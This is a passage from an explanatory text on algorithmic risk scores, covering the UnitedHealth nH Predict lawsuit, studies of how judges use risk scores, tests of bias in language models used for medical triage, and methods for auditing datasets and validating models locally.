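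The complaint's most quoted claim is that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". Potter (2026), a prominent critic of the insurance industry, nonetheless makes clear in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that this figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so this is another case of selective labels. Potter reports that across all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of denied requests for advance approval and won more than 80% of those appeals. Of 1,000 such denials, about 120 would be appealed and 96 reversed. The share of wrong denials could then be anywhere from about 10%, if every unchallenged denial was right, to 98%, if every unchallenged denial was wrong.

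The complaint also says only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but its source for that figure covers plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage. The plaintiffs' own appeals had mixed results. An independent reviewer restored Glennette Kell's coverage in September 2023, then upheld a new denial two weeks later. Another upheld the denials that Carol Clemens and Frank Perry appealed to it.

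UnitedHealth Group replies in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that nH Predict does not decide coverage. The company says the tool helps staff and families plan for discharge, for example by arranging care at home. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but can't refuse it. Only physicians can refuse it, and the company says they assess each patient individually without relying on nH Predict.

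However, the memorandum also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care. The tool could therefore affect coverage even if no physician ever looked at it. If it predicts a short stay, the coordinator may review the case sooner and refer it sooner to a physician who can end payment. How much this matters depends on how thoroughly the physicians review cases.

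### The Medicare coverage rule

Under the Medicare statute, a stay in a skilled nursing facility qualifies if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only as an inpatient there. A forecast based on how long similar patients stayed doesn't show whether a particular patient meets those conditions. It may also reflect past payment decisions, because some of those patients may have left when their insurer stopped paying rather than when they had recovered.

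Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual's circumstances, including medical history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, said in guidance a month later that a plan may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay, but can't end care based on that prediction alone. The plan must first reassess the patient and find that he or she no longer qualifies.

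The court may never decide whether UnitedHealth complied with this rule. Lokken's coverage ended before the rule took effect, and in February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The plaintiffs can still argue that UnitedHealth broke its contractual promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions (*Order*, 2026). The company does not have to disclose the tool's data, rules or source code, so the plaintiffs may struggle to measure its accuracy. The order did not settle whether the tool decides coverage. It cited a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled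 after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. As with parole in Louisiana, several things changed at once, so the increase can't be attributed to the software alone.

*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. The company has tried to add a defence based on the "filed-rate doctrine", which limits lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with regulators. The plaintiffs argued in August that it was too late to add it (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave to Amend Pleading*, 2026).

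### Whether people supply the missing facts

Under Louisiana's law, the score takes precedence over human judgement, whereas the Medicare rule gives priority to an individual assessment over the forecast. American courts provide the best evidence on how people use a score they are free to override.

In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and recommended release without cash bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges could override the recommendation if they gave a reason. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) compares decisions before and after the change. Judges had previously released similar shares of Black and White defendants without cash bail. Afterwards, the share rose to more than 35% for White defendants but only to a little over 25% for Black defendants. The gap arose partly because judges in Whiter counties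 changed their practice more. Among defendants with moderate scores, judges also overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for similar White defendants. They may have had good reasons in individual cases, but rare, decisive facts would not easily explain a consistent racial difference.

In 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing people convicted of drug offences, theft and fraud. The state wanted to divert the least risky 25% of those bound for prison to alternatives such as probation. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied how sentences changed when judges began to receive the scores. People with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges seemed to use the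 scores less over time.

One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whose scores were high because young people reoffend more often. The judges were following a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for mercy, not supplying a missing fact, since the score already included age. Overriding the score for this reason makes the decision a less accurate forecast of crime, but the sentence may still be right.

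A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives cleaner evidence because chance determined whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), Imai, Jiang and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases, about half of which came with the score. They found that seeing it had little overall effect on bail decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. In a further analysis, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found that the score's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the recommendations automatically would generally have led to worse decisions than the judge's own.

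That is the best result here for human judgement, but it concerns one county and one simple score. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city who could override a score's recommendation, and its results mostly favour the score. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% beat the algorithm. The New York City simulations, in which a model could reduce crime without more jailing, also favour the score. The doctors who reviewed the cost-based score for care management did very little to correct its error.

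People who can override a score therefore won't necessarily do so well, and the way an organisation presents the score can also discourage good overrides. The Dutch probation service's training podcast, for example, compared unaided judgement to a coin toss. But the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm show that some people do find facts that a score leaves out. A parole board should have a better chance of finding them than a bail judge, who often decides within minutes, because the board can read years of prison records. Even so, a board may not use those records. New York's board had them, and its decisions were only weakly related to prisoners' risk of reoffending.

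## Language models that read the case record

A parole board or a busy doctor may not use everything in a long file, but a language model can read all of it. Developers train these models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and then to follow instructions. A hospital can give a model a patient's notes and ask how urgent the case is, without choosing inputs or estimating a weight for each.

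Language models that read the case record could solve part of the problem of omitted facts. If Gene Lokken's therapist noted that he had spent a month without physical activity, a language model could use that to estimate how long he needed care. But anything else in the notes can also change the model's estimate, including the opinions of whoever wrote them.

### What else the model takes in

*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives pairs of phrases that doctors might use for the same patient. One doctor writes that the patient still has pain of 10 out of 10, and another that he "is insisting" on it. Both report the same pain, but the second casts doubt on it. Staff can also copy such terms from one note to the next, as *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out. A model that reads the whole record may then treat one doctor's doubt as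 several separate observations.

When the notes leave something out, a model may fill the gap with what was typical in its training text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reviews several examples from older models. GPT-4 produced stereotyped patients when researchers asked it to write case descriptions. Given real cases, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients. As with the care management score, these predictions could be accurate about spending but still be a poor guide to need.

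Caruana's colleagues could find the faulty weight for asthma in a regression and change it. A language model has billions of weights and no single weight for a word such as "noncompliant", so researchers usually test it by giving it inputs and examining its outputs.

### Changing one detail at a time

Researchers usually run a counterfactual test, in which they change only one detail of a case and compare the answers. Suppose a model judges 1,000 emergency cases, and adding the word "homeless" changes 120 of its answers. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to an identical prompt. If running the original prompts again changes 90 answers, most of the 120 changes are probably due to this randomness.

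The direction of the changes is more informative, because random changes should raise and lower urgency about equally often. If 90 of the 120 changes lowered the patient's urgency and 30 raised it, the label lowered urgency in a net 60 cases, or 6%.

Researchers use the term "noise floor" for how often a model's answer changes when the prompt stays the same. Young and Matthews describe work by Bellibatlu and colleagues, who found noise floors of 2.5% to 23.7% across six models making clinical decisions. One model's noise floor was 17.9% for decisions about controlled drugs but 2.2% for decisions about intensive care. The number of answers that change in a test is therefore weak evidence of bias unless the noise floor is also reported.

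### Race, income and housing

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and his co-workers tested how demographic labels affect language models' medical recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ were more likely to be sent for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations.

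*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier, smaller version of the study, gives effect sizes for individual models. It used 500 invented cases and 23 labels, and compared each labelled case with the same case unlabelled.

| Model | Label | Recommendation | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Homeless | Mental health assessment | +73.3% |
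| GPT-4o | Transgender man | Mental health assessment | +40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Homeless | Level of care, from outpatient to intensive care | +13.6% |
| Qwen2-72B | High income | Further testing | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Black | Urgency | +2.7% |

The smallest of these effects are weak evidence. The study's 23 labels, four questions and nine models allow 828 comparisons, and about 41 would pass its 5% significance threshold by chance. The result for Black patients in Llama 3.1 70B passed narrowly (p = 0.035), while the mental health results were far too large to be due to chance.

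A change in the answer is also not always a mistake, since a doctor may have good reason to admit a homeless patient who has nowhere to recover. It is much harder to think of a clinical reason for giving richer patients more scans. Several of the labels for disadvantaged groups led to more intervention rather than less.

All the models in the smaller study date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones. Young and Matthews tested 17 models in November 2026, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They used six cases of acute pain and 50 cases written by clinicians, and varied the patient's race and sex. Sometimes they stated race and sex outright, and sometimes they gave only a name, such as Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington, because a model trained to be careful about race might be careful only when race is stated.

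None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main study remained significant after correction for multiple testing. On the clinicians' cases, 237 of 238 differences in estimated pain were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The results on opioids were less precise, and the smaller first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. But the share of responses that gave the same White male patients the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and settings.

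This is good evidence that these models do not reproduce the undertreatment of Black patients' pain when they assess a short, tidy case, but it does not cover every task. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an October 2026 experiment in which Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher Yang combined five open-weight models into teams that discussed emergency cases. Adding the word "Black" to a patient's description made the team's decision more urgent in 57 of 60 runs and did not change it in the other three. The shift was very consistent in direction, but the count does not show how large it was.

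The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the few differences that Young and Matthews found within single models also favoured Black patients. Greater urgency can still do harm, since moving one patient up an emergency queue moves others down. The way the question is asked may also explain some of the disagreement. Vohra and Ravikiran, whose work Young and Matthews cite, found no significant effect of names in 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage. However, asking models to rank people instead of rating them had effects as large as the demographic ones.

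### Stigmatising details in emergency triage

Most of these tests compare two versions of a case and have no right answer. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center avoided this problem in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the researchers used records of real emergency visits at two institutions, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and Stanford Medicine. They matched each patient with another who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, then asked three open-source models which of the two was more likely to deteriorate. Since the researchers knew which patient had later deteriorated, they could tell when an added detail made a model's choice worse.

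With neutral clinical information, all three models performed well above chance. Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that the researchers then added 18 kinds of detail and made 221,556 comparisons. Describing the sicker patient as a frequent visitor switched the model's choice to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shifts, which agrees with Young and Matthews's finding on race.

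The wording of a detail also had an effect, with stigmatising versions causing 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harmful switches than neutral ones. Random variation affects both versions, so it is less likely to explain this gap than to explain a raw count of changed answers.

But some of the paired versions differ in more than tone. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". These are different medical situations, and a doctor should respond to them differently. The test also can't show whether frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients who look equally ill, because the researchers attached the label to patients whose outcomes were already fixed. It does show that one line in the record can lead a model to give lower priority to a patient who is about to get worse. The models compared only two patients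 at a time, and results varied widely between models, so the figures may not apply to a full waiting room or to a newer system.

Huang and colleagues tested nine more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. Clinical experts wrote four neutral cases, one each for sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. The researchers then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences with versions that expressed doubt, or that blamed or disparaged the patient, but left vital signs and laboratory results unchanged. Each model chose one of four treatment options. The most dismissive option scored 0, the two intermediate options scored 50 each, and the most comprehensive scored 100.

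All nine models recommended less intensive care when the notes were stigmatising. One stigmatising sentence was enough to change decisions, and more sentences had a larger effect. Copied notes are therefore a particular concern, because copying repeats a judgement without adding evidence for it.

For sickle cell pain, the scoring gives the most points to the largest dose of hydromorphone, a strong opioid, so a lower score means less treatment but not necessarily worse treatment. Some pairs also differ in their facts, as in the Southwestern study. A patient who "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" is not quite the same as one who sometimes needs more than his prescription. Still, the pattern held for all nine models and all four conditions, and many of the changes affected only the tone.

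Huang and colleagues had run the models with step-by-step reasoning off or at its minimum. Increasing it reduced the effect but did not remove it. First asking a model to rewrite the notes in neutral language worked less well, apparently because the models often failed to recognise the stigmatising phrases that influenced them. A model trained specifically to recognise such language can do much better. In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, a small Llama 3 model classified intensive care notes as stigmatising or neutral with 97.2% accuracy, and did equally well on notes from another health system.

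### Spelling, tone and spacing in patients' messages

The way patients write can have a similar effect. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested four models on questions from 61 cancer patients' files and 147 posts on a Reddit medical forum. The models, all now old, were GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. The researchers changed each message in nine ways meant to preserve its medical content, and checked whether the model advised the patient to manage at home.

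The table gives the increase over the noise floor, in percentage points. The last column counts cases in which the change led a model to recommend self-care when doctors said the person needed more.

| Change to the message | Advice on self-care changed | Wrongly switched to self-care |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
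| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Typing errors changed the advice fairly often but caused relatively few dangerous mistakes. Dramatic language did the most damage, but this result is the least certain. The researchers used the smaller Llama model to rewrite the messages, and the dramatic versions were 10% to 15% longer than the originals, so the rewriting may have changed more than the tone. The changes to spaces, capitals and typing don't have this problem because a simple program made them. The smaller Llama model also classified the advice in the answers, which could have introduced errors into all the results.

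Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would have missed the shift towards less care. After the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. When the researchers deleted every reference to gender, the models' treatment advice still differed between patients they inferred were men and patients they inferred were women.

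Doctors also react to irrelevant details, so a fair test of language models has to include doctors. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) gave altered cases to clinicians and models, and found that gender cues and writing style affected the models more than the clinicians.

### Evidence in the models' favour

Some evidence suggests that language models can make much better use of the rest of the record than the alternatives do, which would make their sensitivity to wording matter less. HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024) describes a study in which GPT-4 read notes from 10,000 pairs of emergency visits and picked the sicker patient 89% of the time. It did about as well as a doctor who reviewed the notes.

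*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with conventional machine learning for emergency triage. The language models handled missing data and distribution shift better. One plausible reason is that a conventional model learns about a test only from a column in one hospital's database, while a language model has been trained on text about what the test is for. But Lee and colleagues also found biases that depended on combinations of sex and race.

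In *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) found that models working from real records varied widely in how well they agreed with actual triage decisions. Using a structured prompt mattered more than the size of the model, so a hospital could get poor results from a strong model if its prompt was poorly structured.

A dispute over OpenAI's consumer tool, ChatGPT Health, raises the same issue. Researchers tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians soon after its launch in January 2026. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, objected that the test forced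 the tool to choose one of four letters and prevented it from asking questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. They tested GPT-5.2, two Claude 4.6 models and two Gemini 3 models on 17 scenarios, and concluded that the exam format caused the failures.

Their list did not include ChatGPT Health, so this weakens the original finding but can't overturn it. The objection also applies to many counterfactual tests. Omar's models and Huang's had to choose from fixed options, and Young and Matthews required answers in a strict computer-readable format. If the format allowed follow-up questions, such as why a patient had missed his appointments, a model might depend less on the word "noncompliant". But software that sorts a hospital's patients often has to return a fixed category, so the exam format is realistic for that use.

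These studies used invented cases or past records and did not measure whether patients fared better when their doctors had a model's advice. A model that makes some biased recommendations could still improve care if doctors catch most of them and benefit from its other advice, but the evidence on bail judges and care management doctors gives little reason to assume they will.

### What this means for parole and sentencing files

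A parole file, like a medical record, mixes facts with opinions. Suppose an officer writes that a prisoner "says he has not used drugs since 2021", and a language model estimates his risk at 28%. If "says" becomes "claims" and the estimate rises to 33%, he crosses a 30% threshold although his conduct has not changed. The officer may have had a good reason for the more sceptical word, such as a failed drug test that the file does not mention. A board could ask the officer, but the model cannot tell whether there was such a reason or the officer habitually writes "claims" about everyone.

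Prisoners' own words may also affect a model's assessment. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), cited by Young and Matthews, found that language models made covertly racist decisions based on dialect alone. Developers have since replaced those models, so the finding is not evidence about current ones. The reassuring results on names don't rule out dialect bias in current models either. Tonneau and colleagues, also cited by Young and Matthews, ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects. A model that treats the names Lakisha Washington and Emily Walsh alike could still react to the dialect in a prisoner's letter to the parole board.

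Deleting race from the file may not prevent this. Another study in the same review found that models could infer demographic identity from the wording of anonymised résumés, and a parole file usually contains far more text.

The method used at UT Southwestern would be harder to apply to parole. It requires the true outcome for both people in each pair, and a parole board knows how prisoners behave after release only if it released them. Arrest is also a less reliable outcome than organ failure, because the note can affect it. A note that calls someone a gang member may lead police to watch him more closely and arrest him more often, while a stigmatising note does not usually cause a patient's organs to fail. A model that gave the gang note too much weight as evidence of crime could then look accurate, because the note had helped cause the arrests.

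## Checking data and model against the setting before use

A hospital or parole agency can find many of these faults before a score affects anyone. It makes sense to start with the questions that need no data and leave live testing until last, because if a score fails an early check, the agency can skip the later ones.

### Whether to use a prediction at all

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that agencies should presume a score illegitimate until its developer justifies it. "Predictive optimization" is their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and examined eight closely, including COMPAS and the care management score that predicted spending.

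Their seven objections include faulty labels, distribution shift and unequal errors between groups, which are familiar by now. Another is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. For example, a student may be very likely to drop out of college because he is moving to another city, and extra tutoring won't keep him there. The college needs to know whom tutoring would help, and it can't learn that just by predicting who will leave.

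People may also change their behaviour to get a better score. One proposal for allocating donated kidneys would have ranked patients by how long they were likely to live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have ranked higher, which would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys. This concern helped to defeat the proposal. The remaining objections are that social outcomes are hard to predict by any method, and that a proper appeals process takes up much of the time that automation saves.

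Wang and colleagues found some evidence for every objection in all eight cases, but in more than half of the 56 combinations the evidence was partial or circumstantial. They attribute this partly to secretive developers, which is plausible. Because the evidence is limited, the study gives stronger support for asking every developer these questions than for assuming the answers.

Green (2020) argues in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* that scores move discretion in criminal justice to less visible places rather than removing it. People still decide how to fill in the form. In 2016 a New York prisoner was denied parole after a rehabilitation coordinator answered "yes" to a question about notable disciplinary issues, although the prisoner had had no infractions in ten years. People also set the thresholds for risk categories, and the highest category of some tools corresponds to a rearrest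 rate as low as 3.8%. In New Jersey, after several people released on gun charges were rearrested, the Attorney General's office pressed the courts to make the tool recommend detention for everyone facing those charges, whatever their predicted risk.

Defenders of prediction reply that some decisions need only a forecast. Someone choosing whether to carry an umbrella needs to know the chance of rain, and carrying one won't affect the weather. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) describes how economists have applied this idea of "prediction policy problems" to health, courts and hiring. Wang and colleagues say they have not found a real case as simple as the umbrella. A judge deciding on bail needs to know the risk of detaining a defendant as well as the risk of releasing them. Jail keeps a defendant from missing court, but Green cites evidence that pretrial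 detention makes people more likely to plead guilty and to commit crimes later.

The reply to Green is stronger. A judge without a score also has a threshold, but nobody can inspect it. According to a review of the law professor Christopher Slobogin's book *Just Algorithms*, federal bail law allows detention of people who pose "a danger" without saying how probable the danger must be. A tool's designer must choose a threshold, an outcome and a time period, and the public can dispute those choices if the agency publishes them.

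The case against a score also depends on the alternative. Wang and colleagues suggest giving priority to broad categories of people, or drawing lots among everyone who meets a minimum standard, though they accept that lotteries may not suit bail. Choosing by group can work well. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) summarises a mathematical model in which choosing individuals beats choosing whole groups only if inequality between groups is low and the budget is high. If most patients at one clinic need extra help and few at another do, a health system with limited money could help everyone at the first clinic. Scores have a stronger case when the alternative is unaided judgement, given how experts have performed against formulas.

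Before buying a score, an agency should be able to say what it will do for or to a person who scores high, and why it believes this will help. In an interview with Hendrix, *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* (2026), Green recalls how he learned the value of asking this. As a new graduate, he helped build a model of which properties in Memphis needed investment, but the city did not have the money to act on it. His later outline of a data science project puts diagnosing the problem and developing a strategy for reform before choosing what to predict.

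### Auditing the dataset

If a prediction would help, the agency can examine the data behind it. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with written answers to standard questions, such as why it was collected, whom it covers, who labelled the cases, and which uses its creators advise against. STANDING Together, an international project, published 29 recommendations for health data in December 2024. The project asks people who compile a dataset to report which groups are missing or poorly recorded, and people who build models from it to check how well the models work for groups at risk of harm.

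Documents such as datasheets take little effort to produce and can reveal a mismatch before anyone runs a model. If a datasheet had stated that "work" meant at least four hours of paid employment a month, the Dutch probation service would have known not to count volunteers as working. But a datasheet contains only what its writers knew and thought worth recording, and it can't show which of those facts a model will exploit.

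G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, is meant to find such shortcuts before anyone trains the model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) calculates two quantities for each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph.

"Utility" is how much the attribute reveals about the label. Suppose a cancer clinic and a general clinic each supply 500 photographs of skin lesions, and that 80% of the cancer clinic's lesions are malignant but only 20% of the general clinic's. Half of all the lesions are malignant, so without further information the label is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the clinic reduces this to 0.72 bits. The utility of the clinic is the difference:

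utility = H(Y) − H(Y|A) = 1 − 0.72 = 0.28

Here H is uncertainty, Y is the label, and A is the attribute. If both clinics had the same share of malignant lesions, the utility would be zero.

"Detectability" is how accurately a computer can predict the attribute from the data the diagnostic model will receive. To measure it, the researchers train a separate model to predict the clinic from the photograph, then test it on new photographs. If the clinics use different cameras, its predictions will be accurate. They might also be accurate because the model recognises cancer, so for images like these the researchers train one prediction model on malignant lesions and another on benign ones. An attribute is a likely shortcut only when both quantities are high. If the clinics' photographs were indistinguishable, a diagnostic model could not use the clinic as a clue, however informative the clinic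 was.

The table gives their results for ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions. On both scales, 0 means no information.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

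The riskiest attributes are those that describe the photograph rather than the patient. An image's original size probably indicates which camera or clinic it came from, and the guessing model could recover that size even after the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives a similar example. Cancer clinics often photograph lesions beside a ruler to track their growth, and a model that has learned to associate rulers with cancer may miss cancers in patients' own phone pictures.

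Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much a shortcut could reduce a model's performance by adding an artificial mark to the images, training a model on them, and then reversing the relation between mark and diagnosis in the test data. With a mark as informative as the year or image size, AUC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly the worst case, because such patterns seldom reverse completely in real hospitals.

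They also audited 5,201 passages from clinical notes that experts had labelled for stigmatising language. In two of the three tasks, the medical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still make different errors by race, because it would treat paediatric patients differently as a group, and about 95% of them were Black. In a third dataset, of 34,386 intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading, which can reflect a hospital's practices as much as a patient's health.

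G-AUDIT can't distinguish a shortcut from a real sign of illness. Being on a ventilator is easy to detect and may predict death for good medical reasons, so a clinician still has to judge which it is. G-AUDIT can't test an attribute that nobody recorded, and it can't show that the label is wrong, because it measures utility against that label. It does not test whether a group has enough cases. Skin colour has a utility of zero in the table, but models trained mostly on light skin can still miss cancers on dark skin.

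### Testing the model on local cases

External validation shows whether a model can work outside the data it came from. A site that plans to use the model also needs local validation, on its own recent cases, to show whether it works there. Even a very large dataset does not replace this local test. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial score tested in Dane County, used 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. Yet Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, which leads courts to detain too many people.

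The hospital or agency should first calculate a few scores by hand from the published formula and compare them with the software's output. Checking the scores of ten prisoners and ten non-prisoners this way would have been enough to reveal the swapped formulas in the Dutch version of OxRec. The hospital or agency should then run the unchanged model on recent local cases and compare its predictions with the outcomes, overall and then for each group. It should also count the alerts the model produces at the threshold it plans to use.

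The precision of this test depends mainly on the number of people who had the outcome. If O people had it and the base rate is p, chance alone can move the ratio of actual to predicted outcomes by about:

margin = 1.96 × √((1 − p)/O)

Suppose a hospital tests a sepsis model on 2,000 patients, of whom 80 (4%) developed sepsis. The 95% margin of error on that rate is about 21% of the rate itself, so the model could overestimate or underestimate risk by a fifth without the test revealing it. For a group that makes up a tenth of the patients and has eight cases, the margin is 68%, which makes the result almost useless.

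In their 2019 paper on calibration, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 people with the outcome and 200 without it for plotting predicted against actual risk. With 200 cases, the margin of error falls to 14%, but this hospital would need 50,000 patients to have 200 cases in the smaller group. Few hospitals can assemble that many recent cases, so they must either use older records, from when practice may have been different, or pool data with other hospitals, whose practices may differ. A hospital that can do neither should report the margin of error with the result, because "no significant difference between groups" may only mean that there were too few cases to find one.

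A local test uses local records, so it can't detect a label that is wrong everywhere or show how prisoners the board never released would have fared.

### Finding the cause of a loss of accuracy

If the model does worse locally, the agency needs to know why before it can choose a remedy. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the drop in performance into a part due to a change in the people and a part due to a change in the relation between their traits and the outcome. In their example, a model that predicts who has a job is right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where it was trained, but only 61% in Maryland.

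The two places can be compared only for the kinds of people who live in both, so the researchers construct a "shared" population that gives the most weight to kinds of people who are common in both. If a kind of person makes up a share p of one population and q of the other, its weight is proportional to pq/(p + q).

The following invented figures are for a parole tool trained in State A and used in State B.

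| Age | Share in A | Share in B | Shared population | Wrong in A | Wrong in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 20% | 40% | 33% | 40% | 40% |
| 30 to 60 | 80% | 40% | 67% | 20% | 30% |
| Over 60 | 0% | 20% | 0% | – | 50% |
| All | | | | 24% | 38% |

The error rate rises by 14 percentage points, which the method splits into three parts:

- State B has more young people, who were already hard to predict. With State A's error rates, the shared population would have an error rate of 26.7%, so this adds 2.7 points.
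- People of the same age behave differently, or officials record them differently. With State B's error rates, the shared population has an error rate of 33.3%, which adds 6.7 points.
- State B has people over 60, whom the model never saw in training. Including them, and State B's actual mix of ages, adds the last 4.7 points.

The developers may need a different response for each part. They could give more weight to State A's young prisoners when they refit the model. To deal with a change in behaviour or recording, they need new data from State B or better inputs. For people over 60, they need data on people of that age.

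Real models have too many inputs for a table like this one, so Cai and colleagues train another model to guess which place each person comes from. People it can't place with confidence get the most weight in the shared population. The method still needs some local outcomes, though fewer than training a new model would. It also can't explain a change in the relation. Researchers tested OxRec in England, where the police data counted suspects as well as convicted people. Had they used this method, it might have attributed much of the gap to changed behaviour when the records had changed. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the first and last parts is somewhat arbitrary, so an agency shouldn't read much into a small difference between them.

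### Running the model silently

A silent trial can show whether the software receives the right data at the right moment, which a test on old records can't. The hospital connects the model to its live records and stores each score, but hides the scores from the staff who treat patients. It should choose the threshold, the outcome and the length of the trial beforehand, so that nobody can adjust them to make the model look better. The people who judge whether the outcome occurred should not see the scores either.

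The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto tested a model that reads ultrasound images of babies' swollen kidneys and predicts which ones have a blockage. It used a silent trial, in which the model's predictions did not affect treatment (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, *The silent trial*, 2022). The model's AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the trial, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the babies' ages differed from those in the development data, that the blockages were distributed differently between left and right kidneys, and that the images arrived in a different format. After they corrected these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent cases.

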